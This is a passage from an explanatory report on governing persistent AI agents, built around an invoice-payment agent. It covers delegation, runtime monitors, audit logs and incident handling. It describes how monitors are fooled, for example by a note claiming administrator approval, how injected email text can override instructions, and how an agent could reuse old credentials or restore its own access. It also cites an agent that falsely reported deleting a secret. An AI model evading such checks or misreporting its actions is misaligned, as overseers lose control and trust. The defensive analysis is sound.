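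Withdrawing authority (revocation) also becomes harder with several agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that cuts individual links in a network of delegations. A shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent line of authority remains. If finance withdraws its permission from a bank-checking agent that purchasing also uses, the agent can keep working for purchasing. This is sensible if the invoice agent caused the problem, but if someone has hacked the bank-checking agent itself, the company has to cut every link to it.

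### Authority that lasts for months

A delegation token that works for a year is convenient for the invoice agent, but a thief could also use it until it expires. The AgentBound framework in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* addresses this risk with two levels of authority. The standing delegation, signed by the owner, names the agent and sets its maximum scope, its schedule and a fixed expiry date. It cannot be used directly to make a payment. At the start of each working cycle, the system uses it to create a short-lived task credential with a narrower scope.

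If each task credential lasts 15 minutes instead of a year, a thief who copies one has at most 15 minutes to use it. Each credential also contains a hash of the owner's current rules. If the finance manager decides that payments abroad need approval, the agent's next cycle starts under the new rule, and nobody has to authorise the agent again. A badly written rule would take effect just as quickly. If she revokes the standing delegation, the system creates no more task credentials, though an existing one might work until it expires.

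The design suits persistent agents well, but Kaul, Lan and Gupta, who propose it, have not yet published test results. The design also relies on every important action going through AgentBound. If the invoice agent has another route, perhaps through an old password in its memory, it could still reach the bank after its credential expires.

### Owners, registers and expiry dates

A company can revoke an agent's authority only if it knows the agent exists. IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which departments create agents faster than anyone tracks them, and recommends issuing all agent identities and permissions from a central system. NIST points out that agents on employees' own computers are hard to include in such a system. A useful register would list each agent's owner, purpose, permissions, model and expiry date, and the company should regularly compare it with the logins its systems accept.

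The owner should be a person in a particular post, with a named successor who has agreed to take over. Naming both the post and the person helps keep responsibility and knowledge from being lost when someone leaves. When the finance manager changed jobs in March, the personnel system could have alerted her successor. If he had not accepted the agent within, say, five working days, its payments would have stopped. He would have had to read its instructions before anything went wrong, instead of after Norton Packaging complained.

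Expiry dates work in the same way. An agent with an expiry date stops unless somebody decides to renew it, so nobody has to remember to switch it off. A forgotten renewal can leave 40 suppliers a day unpaid, so the company should send reminders and, if the date passes, let the agent go on preparing payments for a clerk to approve. Managers may also renew out of habit, but they are less likely to do so if renewal requires recent test results.

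The company should also ask for evidence before it widens the agent's authority. Suppose the agent starts with a limit of $500 per payment and handles about 3,000 invoices without an error. The company can then be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, or fewer than 10 wrong payments in a year's 10,000 invoices. It would lose less than $5,000 a year, even if it recovered none of the money. Raising the limit to $5,000 raises the potential loss to $50,000. To bring the loss back below $5,000, the company needs an error rate below 1 in 10,000, which requires either three years of invoices without an error or a separate account check.

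This calculation overstates the likely loss, because most payments are smaller than the limit and some of the money would be recovered. But it may also understate the loss if the agent makes more mistakes on $4,000 invoices than on $400 ones, since larger invoices may cover several deliveries or attract more fraud. The company can check this by having the agent prepare the larger payments while clerks still approve them, and counting the corrections.

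### The agent's authorisation record

All of these decisions fit on one page. Kroehl (2026) gives a machine-readable example in *Trust Without Trusting*, a preprint about the system of his own company, MolTrust. It allows a shopping agent to place orders but not to use the shop's administration pages, and it limits the value of each transaction, the number of actions per hour and the hours of the day. It expires after three months. Under Kroehl's rules, the agent may not do anything that the record does not permit, and a prohibition overrides a permission. The invoice company could use the same principles in a record that its staff can read:

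| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Invoice agent 01, with the model and instructions tested in December |
| Principal | The company, through its finance department |
| Owner and successor | The finance manager and the financial controller, both by name |
| Permitted actions | Read the invoice mailbox and purchase orders; match invoices; pay matched invoices to approved accounts; propose changes to supplier records |
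| Forbidden actions | Change bank details; add suppliers; alter orders or payment terms; edit its own permissions or logs; delegate to other agents; anything not listed as permitted |
| Payment limit | $5,000 per payment and $50,000 per day; a clerk approves anything larger |
| Review date | 15 March, with error counts and a sample of payments |
| Expiry | 31 March, with no automatic renewal |
| Stopping conditions | Stop all payments after any payment to a wrong account, a change of model without new tests, or the loss of both owner and successor. Stop payments to a supplier who reports missing money, until a clerk has checked with the bank |

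Each entry prevents some kinds of harm and leaves others:

| Field | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A new model taking over the old one's permissions unnoticed | Faults in the version that the company tested |
| Principal, owner and successor | Complaints that nobody has a duty to answer | An owner who ignores them |
| Permitted and forbidden actions | One persuasive email redirecting a supplier's payments | A clerk approving the same false change |
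| Payment limit | A very large loss in one payment or one day | Small wrong payments that continue for months |
| Review date and expiry | A forgotten agent with working credentials | Errors between reviews, or renewal without a proper look |
| Stopping conditions | More losses after a failure that somebody recognises | Failures that nobody notices or thought to list |

This record would probably have prevented the Norton mix-up. The agent would still have confused the two suppliers, but it could only have proposed the change to Norton Packaging's bank details, not made it. A clerk would have phoned Norton Packaging on the number already on file and learned that it had not changed banks. If she had used the number in the email, she would have reached Norton Print, which would have confirmed the new account. The record should therefore say which number to call.

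The payment limits matter most if someone takes control of the agent. Forty payments of $5,000 would total $200,000 a day, but the daily limit reduces this to $50,000. If nobody notices for five working days, the loss could still reach $250,000. The thief would also have to get an account onto the approved list.

These protections fail if the record is only a document that the agent reads. The payment system has to block forbidden actions while the agent runs. Even then, the record will permit some harmful payments. If a supplier delivers damaged boxes and sends a correct invoice for $3,000, the agent has permission to pay it, even though an experienced clerk would first ask the warehouse whether the company wanted a refund.

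## How can rules be enforced while the system is running?

A list of permitted actions cannot prevent harm that comes from combining them. Suppose the company had let its agent change bank details as well as pay invoices. Both are ordinary office work, but changing an account and then immediately paying the new one is a common pattern of fraud. Similarly, a $1,000 limit on single payments would still let the agent pay a supplier $900 ten times in one afternoon.

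### Rules about sequences

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, call the sequence of steps an agent takes on a task its path, and argue that rules should apply to the path. They define a policy as a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A policy takes four inputs and returns the probability that an agent's proposed next action would violate it. A is the agent, with registered details such as its owner and purpose. P is the path so far, with the type, input and output of each step. The proposed action is s*. Σ holds facts that no single path contains, such as which of the company's agents have opened confidential files. The company's software calculates the probability before the action happens. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision later. In practice, most policies return only 0 or 1.

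| Input | Changed account | Split payments |
|---|---|---|
| A | The invoice agent | The invoice agent |
| P | The agent has just changed Norton Packaging's account, and no clerk has confirmed the change | The agent has already paid the supplier $900 today |
| s* | Pay Norton Packaging $6,000 | Pay the supplier another $900 |
| Σ | No other record of a confirmation | No payments to this supplier by other agents |
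| Result | 1, because the new account is unconfirmed | 1, because the day's total would be $1,800 |

A persistent agent complicates this because a path covers only one task. The email about new bank details starts one task in March, and Norton Packaging's next invoice starts another a week later. The second path contains no change of account, so a policy that checks only P would allow the payment. The company therefore has to keep the unconfirmed change in Σ until a clerk deals with it. It also has to keep the day's payment total there, because each invoice is a separate task.

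The second rule also has flaws. It blocks a legitimate payment when a supplier sends two valid $900 invoices on the same day, so the company needs a way to refer such cases to a clerk. It does not stop ten payments spread over ten days. If two agents check the total at the same moment, both may find that it is zero and each pay $900. Kaptein and Khan's company, Kyvvu, is developing software of this kind. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that delays in updating the software's shared records could let violations through when many agents run at once.

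When several policies apply, the software combines their scores as 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, which is the chance of at least one violation if the policies are independent. Depending on the combined score, the software lets the action through, pauses it for a person to review or blocks it. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of about 0.65, which may be enough to block an action that no single policy would block. If all ten scores are due to the same unusual amount, the formula counts one concern ten times.

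Kaptein and colleagues report no experiments. They say Kyvvu's scores currently indicate how serious a concern is and are not calibrated probabilities, so a score of 0.7 does not mean seven out of ten such actions would be violations.

### What a monitor cannot guarantee

Schneider described the limits of this approach in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), a study of monitors that watch a program's steps and stop the program when its next step would break a rule. In one of his examples, a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and in the second state it allows anything except sending. A monitor for the invoice agent could have the states "account confirmed" and "account changed", and block payments in the second.

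Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad event never happens. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it reaches a step after which no continuation can satisfy the rule. The monitor can therefore act just before that step.

A liveness property, such as "every valid invoice eventually gets paid", requires something good to happen eventually. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) explains that any unfinished run can still be extended into one that satisfies the property. An invoice unpaid in June could be paid in July, so the monitor never reaches a step at which the rule is definitely broken. Stopping the agent would only make payment less likely.

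*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to AI agents. A monitor can enforce a daily cap on payments to each recipient, but it can't enforce a rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. It can't retract a payment once the money has gone, and if it blocks a payment, it may stop one that somebody would have confirmed. The company can often avoid the problem by requiring confirmation before payment.

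Schneider points out that a rule against waiting forever becomes a safety property if it sets a maximum waiting time. The company could require the agent to pay or refer every invoice within five working days, and software could then detect exactly when a deadline passes. But the software could not make a clerk answer the phone or stop time from passing, so it could only raise an alarm.

Another option is to check the agent's plan before the run starts. Schneider's result doesn't apply to this kind of check because it covers only monitors that watch a run as it happens. In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a plan in a small programming language, and a theorem prover checks every route through it. If a rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, the prover rejects any plan that can finish without that step. The agent may still depart from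 an approved plan or crash halfway, so the check doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

Rules such as "act in the client's interest" are even harder to enforce. An agent can break such a rule by doing nothing, for example by never asking for a refund on damaged boxes. Whether a payment served the company's interest may also depend on what would have happened otherwise. Paying early for a discount is a good decision if the company has spare cash, but not if it then can't pay its staff. A monitor has data only on the run that took place. Schneider finds the same difficulty with rules about information flow, which depend on what other runs could have done, and concludes that no monitor can enforce those rules exactly.

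The company can replace the vague duty with narrower rules, such as not paying an invoice while the warehouse has an open complaint about the delivery. These rules cover only the parts of the duty that somebody thought of. For the rest, the company can use another model to judge whether an action seems to be in the company's interest, but that judgement may be wrong.

### Four kinds of control

| Control | Example | What it can catch | How it fails |
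|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instructions | "Ask before paying a changed account" | Problems that nobody listed, if the model interprets the instruction sensibly | The model overlooks the instruction, or text in a supplier's email overrides it |
| Permission limits | No write access to bank details | Every attempt at a forbidden type of action | Harmful uses or combinations of permitted actions |
| Rule-based gates | Block payment if the account has an unconfirmed change | Any sequence covered by a correct rule | Missing rules go unnoticed, and bad rules block legitimate work |
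| Model-based monitors | A second model reads each email and proposed payment | Vague or unfamiliar problems, such as a suspicious tone | Missed violations, false alarms, and text written to deceive the monitor |

He et al. compared several of these controls on 207 tasks with four models. The table shows their results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 50 airline customer-service tasks, with one attempt at each.

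| Control | Completed without a violation | Runs free of violations | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 52% | 82% | $0.32 |
| NeMo Guardrails (a model judges each action) | 54% | 82% | $0.33 |
| AgentSpec (rules checked at each action) | 56% | 86% | $0.34 |
| Agent Behavioral Contracts (rules written as contracts) | 50% | 84% | $0.33 |
| SOTERIA (a checked plan plus a rule-based monitor) | 88% | 100% | $0.80 |

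SOTERIA had no violations on any of the 207 tasks with any of the four models. This is limited evidence, because the researchers counted violations with the same rules that SOTERIA's monitor enforces, and they corrected and added rules while auditing the results. A harmful action that no rule covered would not have counted as a violation. The increase in completed tasks is better evidence, since the benchmark scores completion separately. The researchers attribute the increase to the plan, which gives the agent another way forward when the monitor blocks an action. SOTERIA did much worse on 43 longer tasks with files and documents, completing only 9% to 19% of them, depending on the model.

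Simple gates can also help. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) added four gates to an airline agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and its success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The gain was almost the same in a repeat test with three times as many runs. Nearly all of the gain came from one gate, which checked whether a booking was eligible for cancellation and was right all 161 times it blocked an action. Another gate was right only 5% of the time. GPT-5.2 also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the team did not replicate that result. The gates added little in a retail test where the tools already blocked forbidden actions.

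Writing the rules is hard, even with help from a language model. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a model turned written policies into gates. From "authenticate the user before any action", it produced a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could get past that point. Only 10 of the 79 proposed airline rules and 5 of the 53 retail rules passed software checks for this kind of mistake and for unstable results.

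With the surviving rules in place, the share of record-changing actions that violated the airline's policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The total number of record-changing actions also fell, from 353 to 116. In a separate banking test, the gates reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 46.5% to zero, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 79% to 71%. One rule allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or paid before, so the gate blocked payment of a genuine bill whose account number appeared only on the bill. The same rule would stop the invoice agent from paying any new supplier until a clerk had approved the account. For invoices, the added protection might justify this restriction. Yu and colleagues all work for Corners, the company behind the system.

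A model-based monitor needs no list of forbidden sequences, but making it stricter to catch more violations also causes more false alarms. In Ray's experiment, a small model checked another agent's actions and reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs. But it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. A less strict monitor blocked only 12% of calls, but 30 attacks still succeeded, and the drop from 45 was too small to be conclusive. Monitors are also easy to deceive. In a test of 11 monitors, a short note claiming that an administrator had approved the request clearly raised the miss rates of eight, by 20 to 60 percentage points.

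In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose an internal control, in which the agent itself consults a set of written rules before every important action. They cite research on organisations in which people follow internalised rules more reliably than rules that depend on surveillance. A model can also apply a rule such as "act in the client's interest" to cases that no external gate covers. But Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that a language model doesn't internalise rules as people do, may decide the same case differently on different runs, and can be manipulated by the text it reads. Their method therefore makes more sense alongside external gates than in place of them.

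### Combining the controls

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) combines permissions, sequence rules, a check for drift and several ways of containing an agent. One of its sequence rules starts a 60-second clock when an agent requests a bank transfer and reports a violation if no manager approves in time. The payment system has to hold the money during those 60 seconds so that the transfer doesn't go through before the violation is reported.

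The drift check compares how often the agent takes each type of action now with how often it did earlier, while pursuing the same goal. It might detect a change if the invoice agent began to skip the order database. It would probably not have detected the nine payments to Norton Print, because the agent took the same steps as it does for correct payments.

Wang and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.8% of violations in 1,033 scenarios and blocked 58% of attempts while they were happening. The better of two combinations of existing monitoring tools detected 94% but blocked only 12%. However, Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the agents' activity and judged the results. The experiment shows that the parts of MI9 can work together on simulated logs, but a company can't use 99.8% as an estimate of the detection rate for its own agent.

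### How much can people check?

People can notice problems that no rule covers, but their time is limited. A company with 100 invoices a day and three actions per invoice would have 300 actions to approve. At 30 seconds each, which is too short to phone a supplier, the approvals would take 2.5 hours. Processing the invoices by hand would take five hours at three minutes each, so approvals would use half the time the agent saves.

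Random checks take less time but can miss repeated errors. If the agent makes the same error 20 times and a reviewer checks 5% of payments, the chance of checking at least one of the errors is 64% (1 − 0.95^20). For the nine payments to Norton Print, it would have been 37%. To have a 95% chance of catching an error repeated 20 times, the company would have to check about 14% of payments, and even then it might find the error only after most of the money had gone.

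These figures assume that reviewers recognise an error when they see one. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion without enough scrutiny, makes this doubtful. A reviewer who overlooks half the errors in the sample has a 40% chance of catching at least one of the 20. Having a person review every request doesn't solve the problem either. If one request in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer who handles 300 a day sees a bad one about every three working days, after hundreds of good ones.

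Kaptein and colleagues expect reviewers under time pressure to approve requests without properly checking them, though they give no data. They also note that the path may already contain a violation by the time a request reaches a person. That happened when the clerk relied on the agent's mistaken note about Norton Packaging. An approval screen should therefore show the original email and both account numbers, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary.

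Having people check selected requests usually works better than having them check everything. If suppliers change their bank details 50 times a year, a ten-minute phone call about each change takes just over eight hours. Approving all 300 requests a day takes 625 hours a year, and the reviewer might still miss a false account.

### Changing the model, tools or memory

Any of these controls can stop working when the agent changes. Kaptein and colleagues suggest comparing a hash of the agent's instructions and tools with the registered one before each task, so that an unregistered change stops the agent. However, the hash does not cover notes the agent writes to its memory, which can affect its behaviour just as much.

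Each kind of change calls for a different test:

- After a change of model, the company should repeat its tests on old and recent invoices, using a copy of the agent's current memory.
- After a change of tools, it should check that every rule still covers every route to a payment. If the payment system adds a "pay in batch" function, a gate that watches only the "pay" function will not see it. A default rule that blocks unknown tools closes this gap.
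- After a bulk edit or clean-up of the memory, it should test the suppliers that the deleted or altered notes concern.

The rules themselves also change, and new ones can be tested without blocking anything. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new rule in a mode that only records what it would have blocked. Yu and colleagues replayed one of their rules on records of past runs and found that it would have refused 96% of one tool's calls in successful runs.

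In a staged release, the new version starts with a small share of the work. For a small company, this catches only gross failures. If a new model handles 4 of the 40 daily invoices for two weeks without an error, the company can conclude only that the error rate is probably below about 7%. It can learn more by running the new model on copies of last quarter's 2,500 invoices, with payments switched off, and comparing its decisions with the old model's. If the two disagree on 2%, clerks have 50 invoices to examine, which takes two and a half hours. The comparison does not reveal errors that both models make.

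*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes four stages of autonomy, from an agent that only advises people to one that works independently within set policies. An agent would advance only after showing that it is reliable. The paper illustrates the idea with a customer-service email agent but does not test it. The invoice company could apply the same idea to updates by having a clerk approve every payment a new model prepares until that model has passed the tests.

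Rollback means returning to an earlier version when a new one fails. The old model is easy to restore, but it will read any bad notes the new one wrote. If the company also restores a copy of the memory from last month, the agent loses its notes about this month's payments and may make them again. The payment system should therefore keep its own list of paid invoices and refuse duplicates. Rollback also cannot retrieve money that has already left the bank.

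### Stopping partway through a task

Switching an agent off abruptly can do damage of its own. If the invoice agent stops after sending a payment but before recording it, whoever takes over may pay the invoice again. Wang and colleagues therefore propose four levels of containment:

| Level | What happens in MI9 | What it would mean for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closer monitoring | The agent continues, but people review high-risk decisions | A clerk approves every payment |
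| No new plans | The agent finishes its current task and waits for a review | It completes the open invoice and leaves the rest in the mailbox |
| Fewer tools | The agent loses some tools or gets read-only versions | It can match invoices but not pay them |
| Isolation | The agent continues with simulated responses from its tools | It sends payment requests, but no money moves |

If the agent seems slow or confused, letting it finish the current invoice does little harm. If someone has taken control of it, finishing the invoice may complete the theft, so the company should remove its payment access at once. Investigators can observe the agent safely by isolating it and simulating responses to its actions, but those responses can leave notes in its memory about payments that never happened. The company should discard that memory before the agent returns to work.

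Stopping an agent also has to stop its scheduled jobs and any agents it passed work to. The agent must not be able to change these controls, or it could restore its own access. The company should decide in advance what happens when the monitoring software fails. Reddy and colleagues let an action go ahead if a gate crashes, to avoid blocking good work. Kaptein and colleagues would block everything wherever regulators require guarantees. During such a failure, the invoice company could let the agent keep reading and matching invoices but block all payments. At 40 invoices a day, a two-day failure would leave 80 payments waiting, which is inconvenient but easy to fix.

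### Retiring an agent

Deleting an agent's program does not cancel its passwords and keys. If the company replaces the invoice agent in December but leaves its payment key active, a thief could still use it, and the replacement might even find it in the old agent's memory and get around its own limits. An orderly retirement would go roughly as follows:

1. Stop new work, including scheduled jobs, and hand open invoices and disputes to a named person.
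2. Revoke every credential and delegation, including any that the agent passed to other agents.
3. Try each old credential, and confirm that the mailbox, order database and payment system all refuse it.
4. Redirect suppliers' emails, so that invoices and complaints don't go to a mailbox that nobody reads.
5. Decide which memories to archive, delete or pass on.

The expiry date in the authorisation record helps if someone forgets the second step, but it might leave a key active for months. The last step needs care because the successor will need many of the old notes, such as the one about the supplier that always bills in two instalments. But if the company copies the whole memory, the successor may also inherit the instruction to ignore the account number on Norton Packaging's invoices. A clerk should at least check every note about bank details against an independent source before the new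 agent can read it.

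## Which records, reports and remedies make accountability work?

By the time Norton Packaging complained in May, the company had a new finance manager and its agent was running on a new model. Anyone investigating the missing payments would need a record of who did what, under whose authority, on what information and with which model version.

### What an audit log must contain

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) divides each log entry into eight fields. The table applies them to Norton Packaging's first invoice after the mix-up, which was for $6,000.

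| Field | What it records | Entry for the disputed invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The action the model proposed | Pay Norton Packaging $6,000 |
| Policy check | The rules applied, their version and the result | Payment rules, version 4: refer to a clerk, because the amount is over $5,000 |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and what the screen showed | Approved at 10:42 by a named clerk, who saw the supplier, the amount and the agent's note |
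| Execution | The command that ran | Transfer $6,000 to the account ending 4417 |
| Effects | What changed | The bank accepted the transfer; the invoice is marked as paid |
| Context | The information used and its source | Invoice (account ending 2086); supplier record (account ending 4417); the agent's memory note from the previous week |
| Versions | The model, instructions and tools in use | The model and instructions tested in December |
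| Delegation | Who gave the agent its authority, and within what limits | Standing delegation from the finance manager |

The context field reveals the error, because the agent paid a different account from the one on the invoice. An investigator can then look up the entry that created the memory note and the Norton Print email behind it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls such a trail from source data to effect "decision–action lineage". In a persistent system, the trail has to continue across tasks.

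Two fields in the table go beyond the original design. Bindschaedler and colleagues record the versions of the agent's program and tools but do not list the model separately, and they intended the delegation field for work that one agent passes to another. They also recommend that the approver sign each action cryptographically, because otherwise anyone who can write to the log could enter the clerk's name.

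A log is easier to search when each kind of information has its own field. In a simulated attack, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the record of the safety check on one destructive command. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only that entry. They chose the failures and the questions, so the test does not show how much time a real investigator would save.

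The log should also cover events other than the agent's own actions, such as a gate blocking a payment or a clerk pausing the agent. A summary of an AI logging standard by VDE, a German technology association, lists three occasions for an entry: routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention.

### Why stated reasons are weaker evidence

The agent's stated reason for the payment was that the supplier had confirmed its new bank details by email. A language model produces explanations the same way it produces any other text, so they may not describe what led to the action. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures AI agents, raised this problem in July 2026 with the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* recommends relying on records of inputs, tool calls,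 permissions, approvals and results, and treating a model's account of its reasoning as unverified.

The software around the agent should write the log using responses from the payment system, because the bank's record of a transfer doesn't depend on the model's account of it. The agent should not be able to edit the log. An agent that wrote its own log could record a payment that never happened, just as an agent in *Agents of Chaos* reported deleting a secret that was still in the mailbox.

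Stated reasons are still worth keeping as leads. The agent's note is very good evidence of what the agent relied on later, though poor evidence of what Norton Packaging said. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) describes a way to tie each claim in an agent's answer to its exact wording, the evidence offered for it and the actions behind it. If somebody attaches the same evidence to a different claim, verification fails. Successful verification proves what the agent claimed and on what basis, but the claim can still be false.

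### How a log reveals tampering

A clerk, manager or vendor who made a mistake might want to edit the log. A hash chain makes such edits detectable:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), record(i))

H is the hash function that produces each fingerprint, and h(i) is the fingerprint stored with record number i. The method has four steps:

1. The software hashes the first record together with a fixed starting value, which gives h(1).
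2. It hashes the second record together with h(1), which gives h(2), and continues in this way. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record.
3. At the end of each day, the company sends the latest hash to an outside party, such as its accountant, who stores it with the date.
4. To check the log, an auditor recalculates the hashes from the beginning and compares them with the accountant's copies.

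Suppose the disputed payment is record 6,000 and the log has 12,000 records when Norton Packaging complains. Someone replaces the name of the clerk who approved the payment. Record 6,000 now produces a different h(6,000), which no longer fits the stored h(6,001). If the culprit controls the logging software, he can recalculate every later hash and make the log consistent again. But the accountant has the original hashes from the evening of the payment and every evening since, and none of them match the altered log.

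Bindschaedler and colleagues tested these attacks on a synthetic log of 10,000 events. The chain alone detected edits at nine of the ten positions they tried. It missed the edit to the last record because no later record existed to expose the change. Sealing the records in batches of 100 made that edit detectable too. When the attacker wrote a complete alternative history, checks within the log detected nothing, but comparing the log with hashes stored elsewhere detected every case. These results follow almost directly from the mathematics, so the company can rely on them more than on most agent benchmarks.

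The outside party matters more than the technology. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a tamper-evident log run by the operator still requires others to trust the operator. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish the hashes on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. They estimate that recording 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum's main network or $2.30 on a network built on top of it. They consider this worthwhile when the two sides in a dispute have not agreed on a neutral third party. The invoice company and its suppliers could instead agree on an accountant. If the hashes are deposited daily, someone could still rewrite up to a day's records before the accountant receives the hash.

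### False and missing entries

A hash chain protects whatever the software writes, including false entries. It would preserve the agent's false note about Norton Packaging's bank details unchanged, and an auditor would find nothing wrong with the hashes. It also cannot reveal a payment that never reached the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that nobody can trust entries written after an attacker has taken over the machine.

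The company can catch some of these errors by comparing its log with records that other people keep. A bank statement would reveal a payment missing from the log, but not the Norton mistake, because the log and the bank show the same transfer to the same account. A monthly statement from Norton Packaging listing its unpaid invoices would have revealed that mistake in April.

Companies can also exchange signed records. Kroehl has both parties sign a record of each interaction, so neither can change it alone. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) describes receipts in which one organisation's system confirms that it accepted a message from another's. If the invoice agent had such a receipt for Norton Packaging's complaint, the company could not later deny having received it. In a test, the software accepted or rejected all 2,000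 verification calls as expected. A receipt shows that a message arrived, but not whether its contents were true.

### Governance receipts and replay

A log can show that a clerk approved a payment, but an auditor may also want to know whether the company's rules required that approval. AgentBound, the framework that creates short-lived credentials from a standing delegation, issues a governance receipt for each decision so that the auditor can check this. The receipt identifies the agent, the proposed action, the delegation and the version of the owner's rules, and gives the result of each check. The agent signs the receipt first, and the enforcement service then signs both the receipt and the agent's signature.

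For the $6,000 payment, the delegation check might return "permit", because paying invoices is the agent's job. The owner's rules would return "review", because the amount is over $5,000. AgentBound takes the more cautious result, so the final decision would be "review", with human approval as a condition.

An auditor can later replay the decision by checking the signatures, retrieving the rules that applied in March and running the same checks on the same action. If the receipt shows "permit" but the replay gives "review", something went wrong at the time or somebody altered the evidence. The Norton payment would pass the replay even though the money went to the wrong company, because the rules required a clerk's approval and a clerk approved it.

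AgentBound also has its own benchmark. Each scenario combines an action, a delegation, the owner's rules and the receiving site's rules, and has a correct decision fixed in advance. The benchmark measures the share of decisions that are correct, of violations that get through and of receipts that verify, as well as the delay the checks add. It also compares the full system with versions without one or two of the checks. No results have been published. Even a perfect score would mainly show that the software follows its rules in cases its designers wrote.

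Replaying a rule check is much easier than rerunning the model. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) describes a test that reruns the model on the recorded input with the same settings and compares the new output with the original. A mismatch may reveal that somebody secretly substituted another model. If a substitute has at most a 50% chance of passing each independent check, its chance of passing ten is below 0.1%. But the test works only if the recorded input is authentic. To run it, the invoice company would also need the agent's memory as it stood in March and access to a model that its vendor replaced in April. *Actions with Receipts* separates the two kinds of replay, so an auditor can recheck saved evidence without running the agent.

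### What the log costs and who may read it

The records of an agent this size need little storage. Each event took 512 bytes in Bindschaedler and colleagues' test, so a year's 30,000 actions would take about 15 megabytes. Copies of the invoices and emails take more space, perhaps 10 gigabytes at one megabyte per invoice. Reading the log is a bigger burden than storing it, since a full review would take 250 hours at 30 seconds per action.

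A log that nobody can alter creates a privacy problem when it holds personal data that someone has a right to have deleted, such as a self-employed supplier's bank account or the time a clerk took to approve each payment. The usual solution is to encrypt the data, store it separately and put only its hashes in the log. Destroying the decryption key then makes the data unreadable and leaves the log intact.

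A computer can recover an eight-digit account number from its hash by trying all 100 million possibilities. Kroehl therefore uses keyed commitments, which are fingerprints that nobody can test guesses against without a secret key. Bindschaedler and colleagues use one key to generate the keys for a whole batch of records, so deleting a single record's key achieves nothing while the batch key survives. They do not claim that their method satisfies European data protection law.

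Separate keys also let the company limit what each reader sees. The log may contain one supplier's prices, which other suppliers must not see, and instructions that the software vendor regards as a trade secret. An auditor investigating three payments can receive the keys to those three records only. This protection disappears if a court orders the company to hand over the key for the batch.

The finance manager needs access to the whole log, and a supplier should be able to see the entries about its own invoices. The vendor needs technical details but rarely needs bank account numbers. The company should also record who reads the log, because its supplier names, amounts and account numbers would help a fraudster.

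### Deciding what counts as an incident

A forum, in Bovens's sense, can't question anyone until somebody reports that something went wrong. AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board defines an AI incident broadly: the use of AI causes or materially contributes to harm, financial loss, a breach of law, exposed data, disruption, an unauthorised action or a serious failure of controls. A near miss is an event that could reasonably have become an incident but did not, for example because a control worked. The invoice company could turn these definitions into rules for its staff:

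| Event | Category | Possible internal deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the wrong account | Incident | Call the bank and stop payments to that supplier the same day; tell the supplier by the next working day |
| The agent gets around its payment limit but pays the right supplier | Incident, despite no loss | Remove its payment access at once |
| A clerk's phone call stops a false change of account | Near miss | Record it within a week |
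| The agent refers a correct invoice to a clerk | Neither | Include it in the monthly error count |

Near misses are worth recording because they outnumber losses. If a check stops nine out of ten wrong payments, a company that records only losses discards 90% of its evidence about payment errors.

Reporting deadlines usually have to run from discovery, because nobody can report an error they don't know about. But a company can then delay the deadline by not looking for errors, so the report should give both the date of the error and the date of discovery. For the Norton payments these were about two months apart, and that delay is better evidence of how well the company's controls worked than a prompt report in May would be. AIUC recommends including the time to detection in every report, along with the source of the failure, its consequences, the control that limited the loss and the correction.

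Neither the finance manager who owns the agent nor the vendor that built it should conduct the investigation. AIUC describes three levels of internal review: the owner demonstrates that the system works, a separate function challenges the evidence, and internal audit checks the work of both. It recommends outside experts when a company lacks the skill, independence or access to do this itself. A small company may not have an internal auditor, so its accountant could lead the investigation with help from a technical specialist. The vendor contract needs to grant access to the vendor's logs, because the vendor may refuse a company that first asks after a loss.

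### Audits by a company that also sells insurance

An outside audit can reveal weaknesses before an incident does. AIUC launched AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, in 2025. According to ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate, the standard has 51 requirements and 130 controls, of which 65 are mandatory. Accredited auditors examine the controls, and the audit firm Sensiba says they review production code, configuration and logs. According to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate, which is valid for 12 months, with new technical tests at least every three months.

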